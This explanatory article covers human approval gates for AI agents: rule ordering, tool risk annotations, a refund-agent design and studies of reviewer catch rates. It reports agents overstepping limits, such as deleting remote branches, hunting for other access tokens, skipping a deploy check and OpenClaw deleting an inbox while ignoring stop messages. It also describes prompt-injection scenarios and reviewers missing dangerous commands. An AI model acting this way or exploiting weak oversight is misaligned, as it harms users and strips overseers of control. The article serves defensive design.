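# Human approval gates for AI agents: choosing when to pause and keeping reviewers attentive

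## What an approval gate does

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading a database, sending an email, or moving money. An approval gate is a check in that software that stops a proposed action until a person, called the reviewer, approves or rejects it. The reviewer may be the agent's user or an employee whose job is to answer these approval requests. Developers often call this arrangement "human in the loop."

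The model produces only text and never operates the payment system or the mail server directly. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The surrounding software reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. An approval gate operates after the model writes a call and before the software runs it, when the call has not yet had any effect.

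### One refund, from proposal to execution

An imaginary online shop has a customer-support agent with three tools, for reading orders, drafting emails and issuing refunds. A customer writes that a $62 kettle, order 4417, arrived cracked.

1. The software passes the message to the model, along with descriptions of the three tools. The model replies with a call to the order-reading tool, giving 4417 as the argument.
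2. Reading an order changes nothing, so the software runs the call at once and returns the result: one kettle, $62, delivered on Tuesday.
3. The model proposes a refund of $62 on order 4417, to the original card. So far the refund is only a line of text.
4. The software compares the call with its rules, finds that refunds need approval, and stores the call instead of running it. The loop stops.
5. A reviewer opens the request, compares it with the order and the customer's message, and approves it.
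6. The software picks up the run where it stopped, sends the refund to the payment service and returns the confirmation to the model, which drafts an email to the customer.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with its toolkit, describes nearly the same sequence for a support agent that cancels orders. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool call. The application receives the pending items and the run's state, and once someone decides, it resumes the same run from that state. If the application instead started a new turn with "approved" as a chat message, the model would have to propose the call again and might propose a different one.

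A gate can also sit further from the agent, in front of the outside services it uses. Many agents reach these services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for software to list a service's tools and call them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy between the agent and such a service that checks each call, then forwards it, blocks it or asks the user about it. Wherever the gate sits, it has to cover every route to the action. OpenAI warns that in workflows with several agents, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer, so it advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. For the shop, that means a check on the refund tool itself, which applies whichever agent makes the call.

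### Allow, ask, deny, and what a reviewer can answer

A gate can allow a call to run without review, pause the run to ask a reviewer, or deny the call without involving anyone. The shop might allow order lookups, ask about refunds, and deny any change to a customer's stored card.

Two rules can match the same call. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. Customers can also run small programs called hooks before each call. A hook can deny a call on its own, but if it returns "allow", Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules.

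Docker's agent software has the same three kinds of rule but checks them in a different order: deny, allow, ask. Suppose the shop writes one rule that allows refunds in general and another that asks about refunds above $500. Claude Code checks the ask rule before the allow rule, so a $900 refund waits for a reviewer. Docker checks the allow rule first, so the refund goes through without review. Anyone judging a gate by its rules therefore also needs to know the order in which they are checked.

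Once a request reaches a reviewer, the simplest possible answers are yes and no. LangChain, which makes a widely used framework for building agents, offers more than that:

- **Approve** runs the call as the model proposed it.
- **Edit** changes the arguments first. If the order was for two kettles and only one cracked, the reviewer can halve the refund and let it go through.
- **Reject** blocks the call, and the reviewer can attach a message that goes back to the model in place of a result ("this order was already refunded on Monday").

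In Claude Code, when a user rejects an action in the main conversation without comment, the agent stops. If the user adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working, so a rejection can redirect a task without ending it.

LangChain advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a heavily altered call may lead the model to change its approach and run the tool again, which for a refund would mean paying twice. The framework also has a fourth answer, respond, for tools designed to ask a person a question. Reviewers shouldn't use it to refuse a call, because the software passes the response to the model as the output of a successful call. If a reviewer typed "don't refund this", the payment would stop, but the model would be left with a record of a refund that went through.

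### Why an agent proposes something it should not

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and works towards it but goes past what the user would approve. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted branches of code on a remote server after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and one that tried to alter the structure of a live database. The shop's agent might refund the kettle and then, because the customer sounded upset, refund two earlier orders as well. Anthropic notes that overeagerness is hard to catch because the action looks like sensible problem-solving.

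The second cause is honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For instance, it might treat a shared resource as a test copy. At the shop, it could confuse two customers with the same surname.

The third problem is prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads. A support agent is highly exposed because it reads messages from strangers. For example, someone could include a fake note from the shop's management in a complaint, telling the agent to issue a full refund to a new card.

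The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for misalignment before release.

In all four cases, a gate stops the action regardless of its cause, so a reviewer can block a payment without diagnosing the model. But the reviewer's task varies. A reviewer can spot a refund to the wrong customer if the request shows both names, but can spot the overeager agent's extra refunds only by knowing what the customer asked for.

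### An instruction is not a gate

The simplest way to make an agent wait for approval is to tell it to. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Krebs on Security (2026) describes as most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. According to Yue's account, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Yue asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting mail.

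This happened because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the window holds the data the agent handles as well as the conversation. Yue's real inbox was big enough to fill it. The software then compressed the older text, a step developers call compaction, and lost details, including Yue's instruction, while keeping the main task.

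Yue's messages also failed to stop the agent. In the screenshot Willison describes, Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that, but the agent kept issuing commands to clear everything old. Yue then ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand. According to readers cited by Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw's built-in stop command is the plain word "stop", and none of the three messages consisted of that word alone. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

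*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". It's an easy mistake to make, because the instruction seemed to work in the small test. The test couldn't reveal that the instruction was just more text in the model's input, which the model might follow, misread or lose. Yan concludes more generally that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The agent afterwards saved Yue's request as a permanent rule in its memory file. That rule would survive compaction, but it would still depend on the model obeying it.

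A software gate is code that runs on every call, outside the conversation, so neither a full context window nor a planted instruction affects it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, but only the program determines what it may do. Software gates fail instead when the agent can take the same action in a way the gate doesn't check. Yue's agent deleted mail by running terminal commands, so a gate on a dedicated "delete email" tool would have missed every deletion. The shop has the same problem if its agent can also send arbitrary web requests with the payment system's password.

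### How common approval is in products

Most products have some form of gate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, using material public up to April 2026. They found that 15 of the 21 systems had approval of actions at run time. Only limits on what an agent can reach, such as permitted folders or networks, were more common, at 16 systems, and written policies came third, at 14. Some of those policies amount to Yue's method because they rely on the model to obey a text file. Wang and colleagues call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave."

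Researchers have studied approval much less. Only 5 of the 59 papers propose a mechanism for it. The survey also reports that no product uses a model to judge whether an action fits the user's intent, but it does not count Claude Code's auto mode, which does roughly this.

Wang and colleagues seem to go too far when they read the 15 out of 21 as a sign that human participation is the more reliable foundation. The figure reflects what companies ship and doesn't measure how often a reviewer stops a bad action. A confirmation box is also about the easiest safeguard to build, and the same paper later calls current human participation "broken".

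More useful to a designer is the survey's breakdown of approval into six dimensions. The last column applies each one to the shop.

| Dimension | What products and prototypes do | One choice for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer approves | A single command or call (the usual case), a batch, a whole plan, a file change, or a wider permission | One refund |
| How far an approval reaches | This command, this tool, the plan, the whole session, or a reach that varies with risk | This refund only |
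| What triggers the pause | Every action, a step outside an isolated environment, high estimated risk, a dangerous pattern, a user's rule, or low confidence on the agent's part | Any refund above a set amount |
| Possible answers | Yes or no; yes or no with the choice remembered; approve, edit or reject; graded permissions; approval with comments | Approve, edit, or reject with a message |
| How the product limits requests | Remembered approvals, automatic approval inside an isolated environment, risk screening, one approval per plan or session, or no requests at all | Automatic approval of small refunds |
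| What the reviewer sees | A bare question, the raw command, the command with its risk explained, a comparison of old and new text, a plan, or a summary that expands | The order, the amount and the customer's message |

The dimensions interact, and products don't always combine them well. The most common set of answers is yes or no, with an option to remember the choice, and each "always allow" adds to what the agent can do without review. Reviewers get the most information when they approve file changes or whole plans, but they often see only one line of raw text for single commands, which make up most requests.

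All six choices also draw on the reviewer's limited attention. Wang and colleagues report that a single coding task in Claude Code, such as reorganising the part of a program that handles logins, can set off dozens of approval requests. People who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Suppose the shop sends every refund to one employee, two hundred a day, nearly all for cracked kettles. Each one uses a little of the attention the employee will need at four in the afternoon, when a planted instruction produces a refund to a stranger's card. So a gate on a harmless action causes a delay and can also make the reviewer less likely to catch a dangerous one.

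## Deciding which actions should pause

To choose which actions should pause, the designer first lists every tool the agent can call and the worst thing a single call to each could do, with any arguments the model might supply. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, similarly classified a tool offered through the Model Context Protocol as destructive if even one possible call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

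Finding the worst case can take some investigation. If the shop's email drafts sit in a folder until an employee sends them, the drafting tool can do no worse than produce a bad draft, but if the mail system sends drafts automatically, the agent can email customers, whatever the tool's name suggests. The inventory also goes out of date. The Model Context Protocol specification says a server may change the tools it offers over time (*Tools*, 2026), so the agent should pause by default before using a tool that isn't yet in the inventory.

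### Five questions about each action

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they do if they are wrong. An agent that handles other people's money and records needs three more criteria. Yan's labels for tools cover the sensitivity of the data and whether the effect reaches other people, and Anthropic's rules cover whether the user authorised the action. Together, these sources give five questions for deciding whether an action should pause.

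1. Can anyone undo it? A cancel button doesn't settle this. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. The total is too high, so it cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. In another of their examples, an agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, and the withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier did.
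2. How much harm could it do? For a refund this is an amount of money, and for a deletion it is the number of records and the cost of losing them.
3. Does it affect other people or outside systems? A wrong note in the shop's own records is a nuisance for the shop, but a wrong email reaches a customer.
4. How sensitive is the data? Reading a bank record changes nothing, but it exposes financial information.
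5. Did the user ask for this exact action? A refund for the cracked kettle and a refund for an earlier order that nobody complained about can look identical on the other four questions.

An action can run without review if the answers to all five questions are reassuring. The gate should deny any action that the agent never has a good reason to take, because sending reviewers a request they should always reject wastes their attention. All other actions should pause for review.

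The designer can't tell from the inventory whether an action is what the user asked for, because that depends on the conversation. A fixed rule can only check a rough substitute, such as whether the order number in the refund call matches the one in the customer's complaint.

### One tool, many actions

An approval rule needs to depend on a call's arguments as well as on the tool being called. A $5 refund and a $5,000 refund use the same tool, so a rule based only on the tool would either send every $5 refund to a reviewer or let the $5,000 one through unreviewed. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer attach a small function to a tool. The function receives each call's arguments and returns whether the call needs approval. The documentation's examples pause an email if its subject contains "spam" and a weather lookup if the city is San Francisco. The shop could pause refunds above, say, $25.

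A limit on each call doesn't limit the total, since 200 refunds of $25 also come to $5,000. The function should add up what the shop has already refunded on the order and to the customer, using the payment records because the model could get those figures wrong. Anthropic has a similar rule for commands that a coding agent sends to the operating system. A chain of commands counts as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the rule considers the script's contents.

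The target of an action can matter as much as its size. For example, programmers use the command "git push" to upload changes to a shared copy of their code. By default, Claude Code's auto mode allows a push to the branch that the session is working on, but blocks the same command when it pushes directly to the main branch, which the whole team shares.

A destructive tool can also have a harmless-looking name. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that flagged tools as possibly destructive if their names contained verbs such as "delete", "send" or "deploy", or if their descriptions or code contained certain other signs. To check the program, two language models listed every tool in 40 code repositories. Of the 1,519 tools, 319 were destructive. The program had found 188 of those 319 in the code but flagged only 54 as possibly destructive. A designer who searches the inventory for alarming verbs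 could miss most of the destructive tools.

Conditions on arguments also need upkeep. Huang and Zhou warn that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one becomes hard to maintain. For refunds, conditions on the amount, the card and the order probably identify most of the cases that need approval.

### What tools declare about themselves

Server authors can describe a tool's risk in its annotations, which are optional labels included with the tool's description. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains the four annotations that concern risk and calls each a hint.

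| Hint | What it describes | Assumed if missing | What software might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing in its environment | Not read-only | Skip the approval request |
| Destructive | Changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it | Destructive | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | Not idempotent | Retry after a failure |
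| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems or people | Open-world | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious, but whoever wrote the server also wrote the annotations, so the specification requires software to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. It also recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, without prescribing how.

When the protocol's developers were discussing annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how software could use a flag known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer argued that software should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The project compromised by letting each application decide how much weight to give them. Hosmer's position seems right for the read-only hint, because a malicious server would set it to avoid review. The destructive hint is less of a problem, since wrongly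 marking an action as destructive only causes an unnecessary approval request. A sensible rule is to let an untrusted annotation add a pause but never remove one.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Each server annotated either all its tools or none. Among 98,291 tools, Trofimov and Novikov found that only 12.9% had a usable annotation for whether they were destructive, a question that doesn't apply to read-only tools. Just 3.1% were marked destructive. Meanwhile, tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis by Stein cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026).

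Yao and colleagues traced what 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits do by default when a model calls an ordinary tool. The destructive hint made no difference in 39 of them, and 32 had no approval step. Wang and colleagues found run-time approval in 15 of 21 production systems, but they counted systems that have the feature, not what happens by default. The 41 also include 16 toolkits that leave approval to the application's developer, and several of those offer it as an option.

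Yao and colleagues paired 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools that their program had flagged. If every application followed the cautious defaults and paused unless a tool declared itself read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs with no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets an approval request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count pairs, so they don't translate directly into requests per day. They do suggest that a gate that pauses whenever annotations are missing would request approval for many harmless tools, which the designer could clear in advance using their own inventory.

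Even accurate annotations describe one tool at a time, and some risks come from a combination of tools. Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. Such an agent might obey a planted instruction to collect private data and send it to an attacker. Model Context Protocol gives the example of an email search tool, whose risk depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. The shop's agent already reads customers' orders and strangers' complaints, and email would give it a way to send information out. This is a strong reason to pause outgoing email, even though a single email looks less serious than a refund.

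### What Anthropic blocks

Anthropic ships more than twenty block rules with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. The rules fall into four groups, and Anthropic illustrates them with cases adapted from its incident log. The rules concern coding agents, but most have an equivalent for other kinds of agents.

One group covers destroying or leaking data, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside the company. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

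Another group is actions that weaken security, such as turning off logs, setting up lasting access to the machine or changing the agent's own permissions. These may do no damage at the time, so a designer who looks only at immediate harm would let them through. For the shop's agent, an example would be raising its own refund limit, which it never has a good reason to do.

The rules on trust boundaries cover running code from outside sources, looking for usable credentials, and sending data to a service that the user never named. In the incident log, an agent hit a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. It was only reading files, so a gate that allows every read-only action would have let it continue. Anthropic blocks this kind of search because a token the agent finds might belong to a different task.

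The remaining group covers actions that skip review or affect other people's work. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. In another case, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, so the agent reran it with an option that skips the check.

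In several of these cases, the user had asked for something close to what the agent did. Anthropic's rule is that whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Cancel my job" authorises a cancellation but not the agent's guess about which job. If a customer who has placed two orders that day asks for a refund on "my last order", the agent's choice between them is a reason to pause, even if the amount is small.

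Anthropic published examples but not counts, so a designer can use the log to think of things to check but not to learn which ones come up most often.

### Describing an effect and judging its risk

An inventory is more useful if different people would fill it in the same way. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and selected 120 for three people to label independently. They recorded what each tool does (such as read, delete, send or spend), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment. Agreement was .88 for the type of action and .89 for the other two labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, especially since the selection deliberately included ambiguous tools. However, the labellers saw only each tool's name, description and input format, and didn't check what the tools actually did.

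Yan also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, apply the same definitions to 100 tools that hadn't been used to refine its instructions. Its full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69% of the tools, and its main label matched for 90%. This was much better than keyword matching, but when the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for five of them changed between runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time.

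Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action to see how the errors would affect a gate. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Sending uncertain labels to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interventions from 4% to 7%. Human review didn't catch more of the errors because many of the wrong labels had high confidence scores. Yan concludes that such labelling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. A model could still draft the inventory for a person to correct, which shouldn't take long for an agent with a few dozen tools.

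People may find it harder to agree on whether an action is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded, and sort 125 actions by a coding agent into safe, needing approval or blocked. Their agreement was only 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Some of this disagreement was by design, since the roles differed in their tolerance for risk. Turan treats the models as a stand-in for human raters, but the 0.52 figure is weak evidence of how much real colleagues would disagree.

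The two projects used different raters, material and questions, so the gap between .89 and .52 doesn't establish that effects are easier to describe than risks are to judge. Yao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because the same raters answered two kinds of question about the same tools. Two language models agreed at .93 on how a tool's code asks for confirmation, which is a matter of reading what the code does, but only at .70 on whether the tool is destructive. When two people checked a sample of 60 tools, their agreement with the models was .96 on confirmation and .75 on destructiveness. In all five disagreements about destructiveness, the models had labeled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

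This evidence is indirect, since asking how code confirms an action isn't quite the same as asking what the action does. It still favours an inventory that records effects in plain words. Two employees can check a description like "sends money to a card and can't be recalled", while the label "high risk" mostly reflects how cautious the writer is. Someone responsible for losses can then decide which effects require a pause, so that people argue about how much risk to tolerate once instead of at every request.

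Agreeing on an action's effect doesn't always determine whether the agent should be allowed to take it. In the simulated day Yan used in a user study, three of the four categories of action, including spending money, contained both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it. Allowing all spending would therefore have permitted too much, while banning it would have blocked useful work. Conditions on the amount, recipient or purpose can separate some of these cases.

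### What practitioners would grant

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners who work with coding agents what they allow the agents to do. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Response | Kind of request | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
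| More likely to grant | Work in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Access with clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | A request that doesn't match the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Administrator rights | 56.1% |
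| Would never grant | Deletion | 23.4% |

Almost all respondents were comfortable with read-only access, but the permission they most often refused outright was access to sensitive data, which an agent can get by reading alone. They presumably had ordinary project files in mind when accepting read-only access, and passwords or customer records when refusing access to sensitive data. A gate that skips review for every read-only tool would therefore allow access that most of these practitioners say they would never grant. Far fewer ruled out deletion completely. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, which can make deletions reversible.

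The interviews also support asking whether an action fits the request. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and the agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the practitioner didn't want. Some respondents (30.8%) also said that they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media. They reported what they would do, which may differ from what they click when busy. They were also mostly judging risks to their own machines and code. The shop's agent handles the data of customers who never see an approval request, so the shop has reason to be stricter about personal information than its employees would be about their own.

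### Rules for the refund agent

The table below applies the five questions to the shop. The $25 limit is an arbitrary stand-in for the largest loss the shop will accept without review. With that limit, the $62 kettle still goes to a reviewer. The gate checks its rules in Claude Code's order, with deny rules first, so it denies a $10 refund to a new card even though the amount is under the limit. If a customer has lost the original card, an employee can make the payment without the agent.

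| Proposed action | Worst case | Can the shop undo it? | Other people and data | Did the customer ask? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order in the complaint, if it belongs to the sender | The model sees details it didn't need | Nothing to undo | One customer's address and purchases | Yes, in effect | Allow |
| Read another customer's order | Private details end up in a reply | Not after the reply goes out | A stranger's personal data | No | Deny |
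| Save an email draft | A bad draft | Yes | Nobody outside the shop | Yes, in effect | Allow |
| Send an email | A false promise or a leak of private data | No | The recipient, and anyone the email mentions | Usually | Ask |
| Refund the order in the complaint to the original card, with the customer's refunds this month totalling $25 or less | A loss of $25 | Only if the customer pays it back | One customer | Yes | Allow |
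| The same refund, with the month's total above $25 | A loss of the full price of the order | Only if the customer pays it back | One customer | Yes, though perhaps not this amount | Ask |
| Refund an order that the complaint doesn't mention | A loss of the full price of that order | Only if the customer pays it back | One customer | No | Ask |
| Refund more than the customer paid, or to a different card | A thief receives the money | Unlikely | A stranger's card | Perhaps, but the message may be a fraud | Deny |
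| Send a web request with the payment system's password | Any payment that the password permits | Unlikely | Any customer | No | Deny, and remove the agent's access to the password |
| Call a tool that isn't in the inventory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ask, then add the tool to the inventory |

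## How well reviewers catch bad requests

Under the shop's rules, a reviewer sees every outgoing email and any refund that takes a customer's monthly total above $25. This protects the shop only if the reviewer rejects the bad requests. The catch rate is the share of bad requests a reviewer rejects, and the wrongful rejection rate is the share of harmless ones. Judging a gate requires both rates, because a reviewer who rejected every request would have a perfect catch rate.

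In three studies from 2026, the catch rates were about 14%, 45% and 60%. The studies tested such different situations that none gives a general figure for human review.

### One dangerous command per session

The lowest figure comes from the largest study. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers the company hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and answered approval requests along the way. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

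The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran Claude Code's automatic reviewer, auto mode, on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they rejected. Anthropic gives the totals and these two counts, and the other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
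|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to accept a command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Six rejections are too few to support firm conclusions about the commands auto mode allowed, but they give little support to the idea that a person will catch what an automatic reviewer misses.

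Testers' rejection rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people down and that auto mode is the better option, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

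### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 answers, chance could have moved the result by only about two percentage points either way. There is more doubt about what the experiment measured.

Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own to lose, and older research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews a 2007 experiment in which 57 people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% clicked through it, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they either felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers had the same reasons to approve, so developers working on their own code might well do better. But the difference in the bank experiment was 17 percentage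 points, and adding that to the testers' 13.6% would still leave them far behind auto mode.

The testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were supposed to be obvious, both of which should have made them more careful.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result gives a good estimate of the average catch rate but doesn't show how much testers differ. Every tester might have about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or one in seven might read every request while the rest read none. A company choosing reviewers would want to know which, because in the second case it could look for the careful ones. The researchers would have had to test the same people several times to find out.

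Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the result in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but it makes the choice of commands important, and Anthropic doesn't list them or say how many different ones it used. Clearly dangerous commands also favour auto mode, which was built to block destructive and irreversible actions. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach (actions beyond what the user had authorised), auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

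The article doesn't report how often auto mode or the testers wrongly rejected requests in the experiment. In the earlier test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, so its 89% probably didn't come from blocking nearly everything. There is no such figure for the testers, so they may have barely looked at the requests, or they may have looked and been reluctant to say no.

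The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but session length may not have caused it. Testers who approve without reading get through requests faster, so they may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Long sessions may also have involved different work. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, or how many testers had seen 50 requests by then. If it chose at random from a fixed number of requests, the case for fatigue would be much stronger.

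Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it would explain only a small part of the failure, because testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it 83% of the time. Some may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their own work. The experiment gives designers no reason to think that reducing the number of requests would alone make reviewers catch most bad ones.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found similarly low awareness in a different setting. In the study, 303 people did everyday and professional tasks, such as picking the best job candidate, with help from an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Among people who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% later said they had noticed anything unusual. Even among those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output looked suspicious, only 25% did. These participants weren't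 approving or rejecting actions, so the figures don't measure how often reviewers catch bad requests. The paper also reports two different sets of group sizes, which weakens the comparison between warnings.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests; it reported 93% in an earlier article. The company acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve requests by reflex. This may be true, but the approval rate can't establish it.

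If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. A reviewer who never reads anything and rejects 3% at random also approves 97%. In general, the rejection rate depends on three numbers:

rejection rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *w*

Here *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *c* is the catch rate and *w* is the wrongful rejection rate. Anthropic's figure sets the left side at 3%, but the three numbers on the right are unknown. The table shows four of the many combinations in which the reviewer rejects 30 of 1,000 requests.

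| Bad requests | Bad requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 29 | 100% |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |

The approval rate limits the share of bad requests a user could have caught. If 10% of requests were bad, a user who rejected only 3% of all requests could have caught at most 30% of the bad ones. Calculating this limit requires an estimate of how many requests are bad, which means independently checking a sample of requests.

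A rejection doesn't always mean that the user caught a bad request. Users can redirect the agent by rejecting a command with a comment, so they may reject a safe command because they want the work done another way. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97%, which means that rejections fell from 7% to 3%, is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the models may have proposed fewer actions that users disliked.

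Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they are shown. This fits Anthropic's view that single commands get less attention. But a plan is a draft that invites changes, and rejecting one may reflect a preference about the design of a program. The gap between 39% for plans and 3% for commands would exist even among careful users if plans needed changing more often.

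Approval rates also don't measure other kinds of supervision, such as interrupting an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt their agents more often. A developer who lets an agent run and stops it when it goes wrong is still supervising it, despite having a high approval rate.

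Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. Doctors override most of these alerts, often correctly, because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or the doctor already plans to monitor the interaction. Some overrides are mistakes, but the override rate doesn't distinguish them from correct ones, so someone has to review individual cases, as with approval requests.

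### Two studies with higher catch rates

Two studies with planted bad requests found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people who saw a conventional approval request rejected 54 of 120 unsafe actions, or 45%. In Yan's study, people asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Both studies also tested other designs, but these two are the closest to an ordinary approval gate.

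| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 45% | 59.6% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | Not reported | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| Bad requests per person | 1 per session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Length | Varied, with some testers seeing more than 50 requests | About 20 minutes | About 11 minutes |
| Participants | 1,053 paid professional testers | 20 unpaid volunteers found through social media | 34 paid US residents from outside the software industry |
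| Main task | Coding | Reviewing requests | Supervising an agent through a simulated day |
| What the request showed | A command | A short description of the action | A plain-language description, including the data, recipient or amount |
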